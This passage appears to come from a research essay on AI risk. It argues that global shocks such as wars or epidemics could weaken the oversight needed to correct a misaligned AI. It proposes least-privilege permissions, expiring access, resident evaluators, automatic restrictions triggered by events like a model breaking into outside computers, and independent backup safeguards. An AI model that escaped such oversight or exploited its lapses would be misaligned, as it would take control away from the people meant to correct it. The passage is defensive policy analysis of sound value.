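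Ord came closer to the question when he suggested that the strain climate change puts on governments and international bodies might raise the largest risks, including AI, by perhaps a tenth. He described this as a rough sketch. In the calculation above, shocks raise the chance that correction fails by 6% if the damage lasts one year and by 17% if it lasts three. Ord's tenth falls between the two, but both sets of numbers are guesses, so the agreement isn't evidence that either is right.

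No one seems to have published a direct estimate of how much a survivable shock lowers the chance of correcting a misaligned AI. Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities for loss of control. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) suggests why such figures are rare. Early research on global catastrophes often equated the risk with the hazard, such as an asteroid or a virus, and neglected how vulnerable the world would be when it struck. Researchers still often study each danger separately, although two that coincide can do more damage than they would apart.

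### What preserved capacity in the cases

Safeguards lasted best when they needed little effort to keep running. In a summary by GCRI, a research institute that studies global catastrophes, Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra describe a safeguard that needs constant effort. In their scenario, people cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, until a war or an epidemic stops the flights. Temperatures then rise quickly and harm a population that the first disaster has already weakened. Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* concludes that whether such a scheme is wise depends partly on how another catastrophe would affect our ability to continue it.

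An AI system that is safe only while a team of people watches it has the same weakness. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task, a limit that keeps working if the team disappears. A company could also make some permissions expire unless a person renews them, so a lapse in oversight would leave the system with less power.

People already in place could often keep working, as the NRC's resident inspectors did in 2020 while the FDA's foreign inspections nearly stopped. The equivalent would be evaluators based permanently at AI developers, with their access written into law.

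Preparation made up for some lost time, as with Kefauver's pending bill after thalidomide and the existing health records used in the RECOVERY trial. AI regulators could agree in advance that certain events, such as a model breaking into an outside computer, automatically trigger a restriction. That would remove the steps of convincing and deciding from the calculation, raising the odds of success during a shock from 33% (five steps at 80% each) to 51% (three steps). An automatic restriction would also produce some false alarms, so it should be easy to lift.

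Strengthening a single step does much less. If a government protected its testers and noticing stayed at 90% during a shock while the other four steps fell to 80%, the overall chance would rise only from 33% to 37%. Separate backups for every step help much more. If each backup worked 70% of the time during a shock, and failed for reasons unrelated to the main safeguard, all five steps would work 73% of the time, compared with 59% in an ordinary year without backups. Dung and Mai argue on similar grounds that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safety technique that fails in different conditions over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the other techniques.

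The Drug Enforcement Administration was this kind of backup when the FBI cut its drug investigations. An AI testing body would need a partner, preferably in another country, with its own funding and a prior agreement giving it access to the same models.

Money helped most when it arrived before people left, as American emergency aid for Russia's nuclear sites did in the winter of 1998. Grants paid several years in advance would likewise reach AI researchers before they left.
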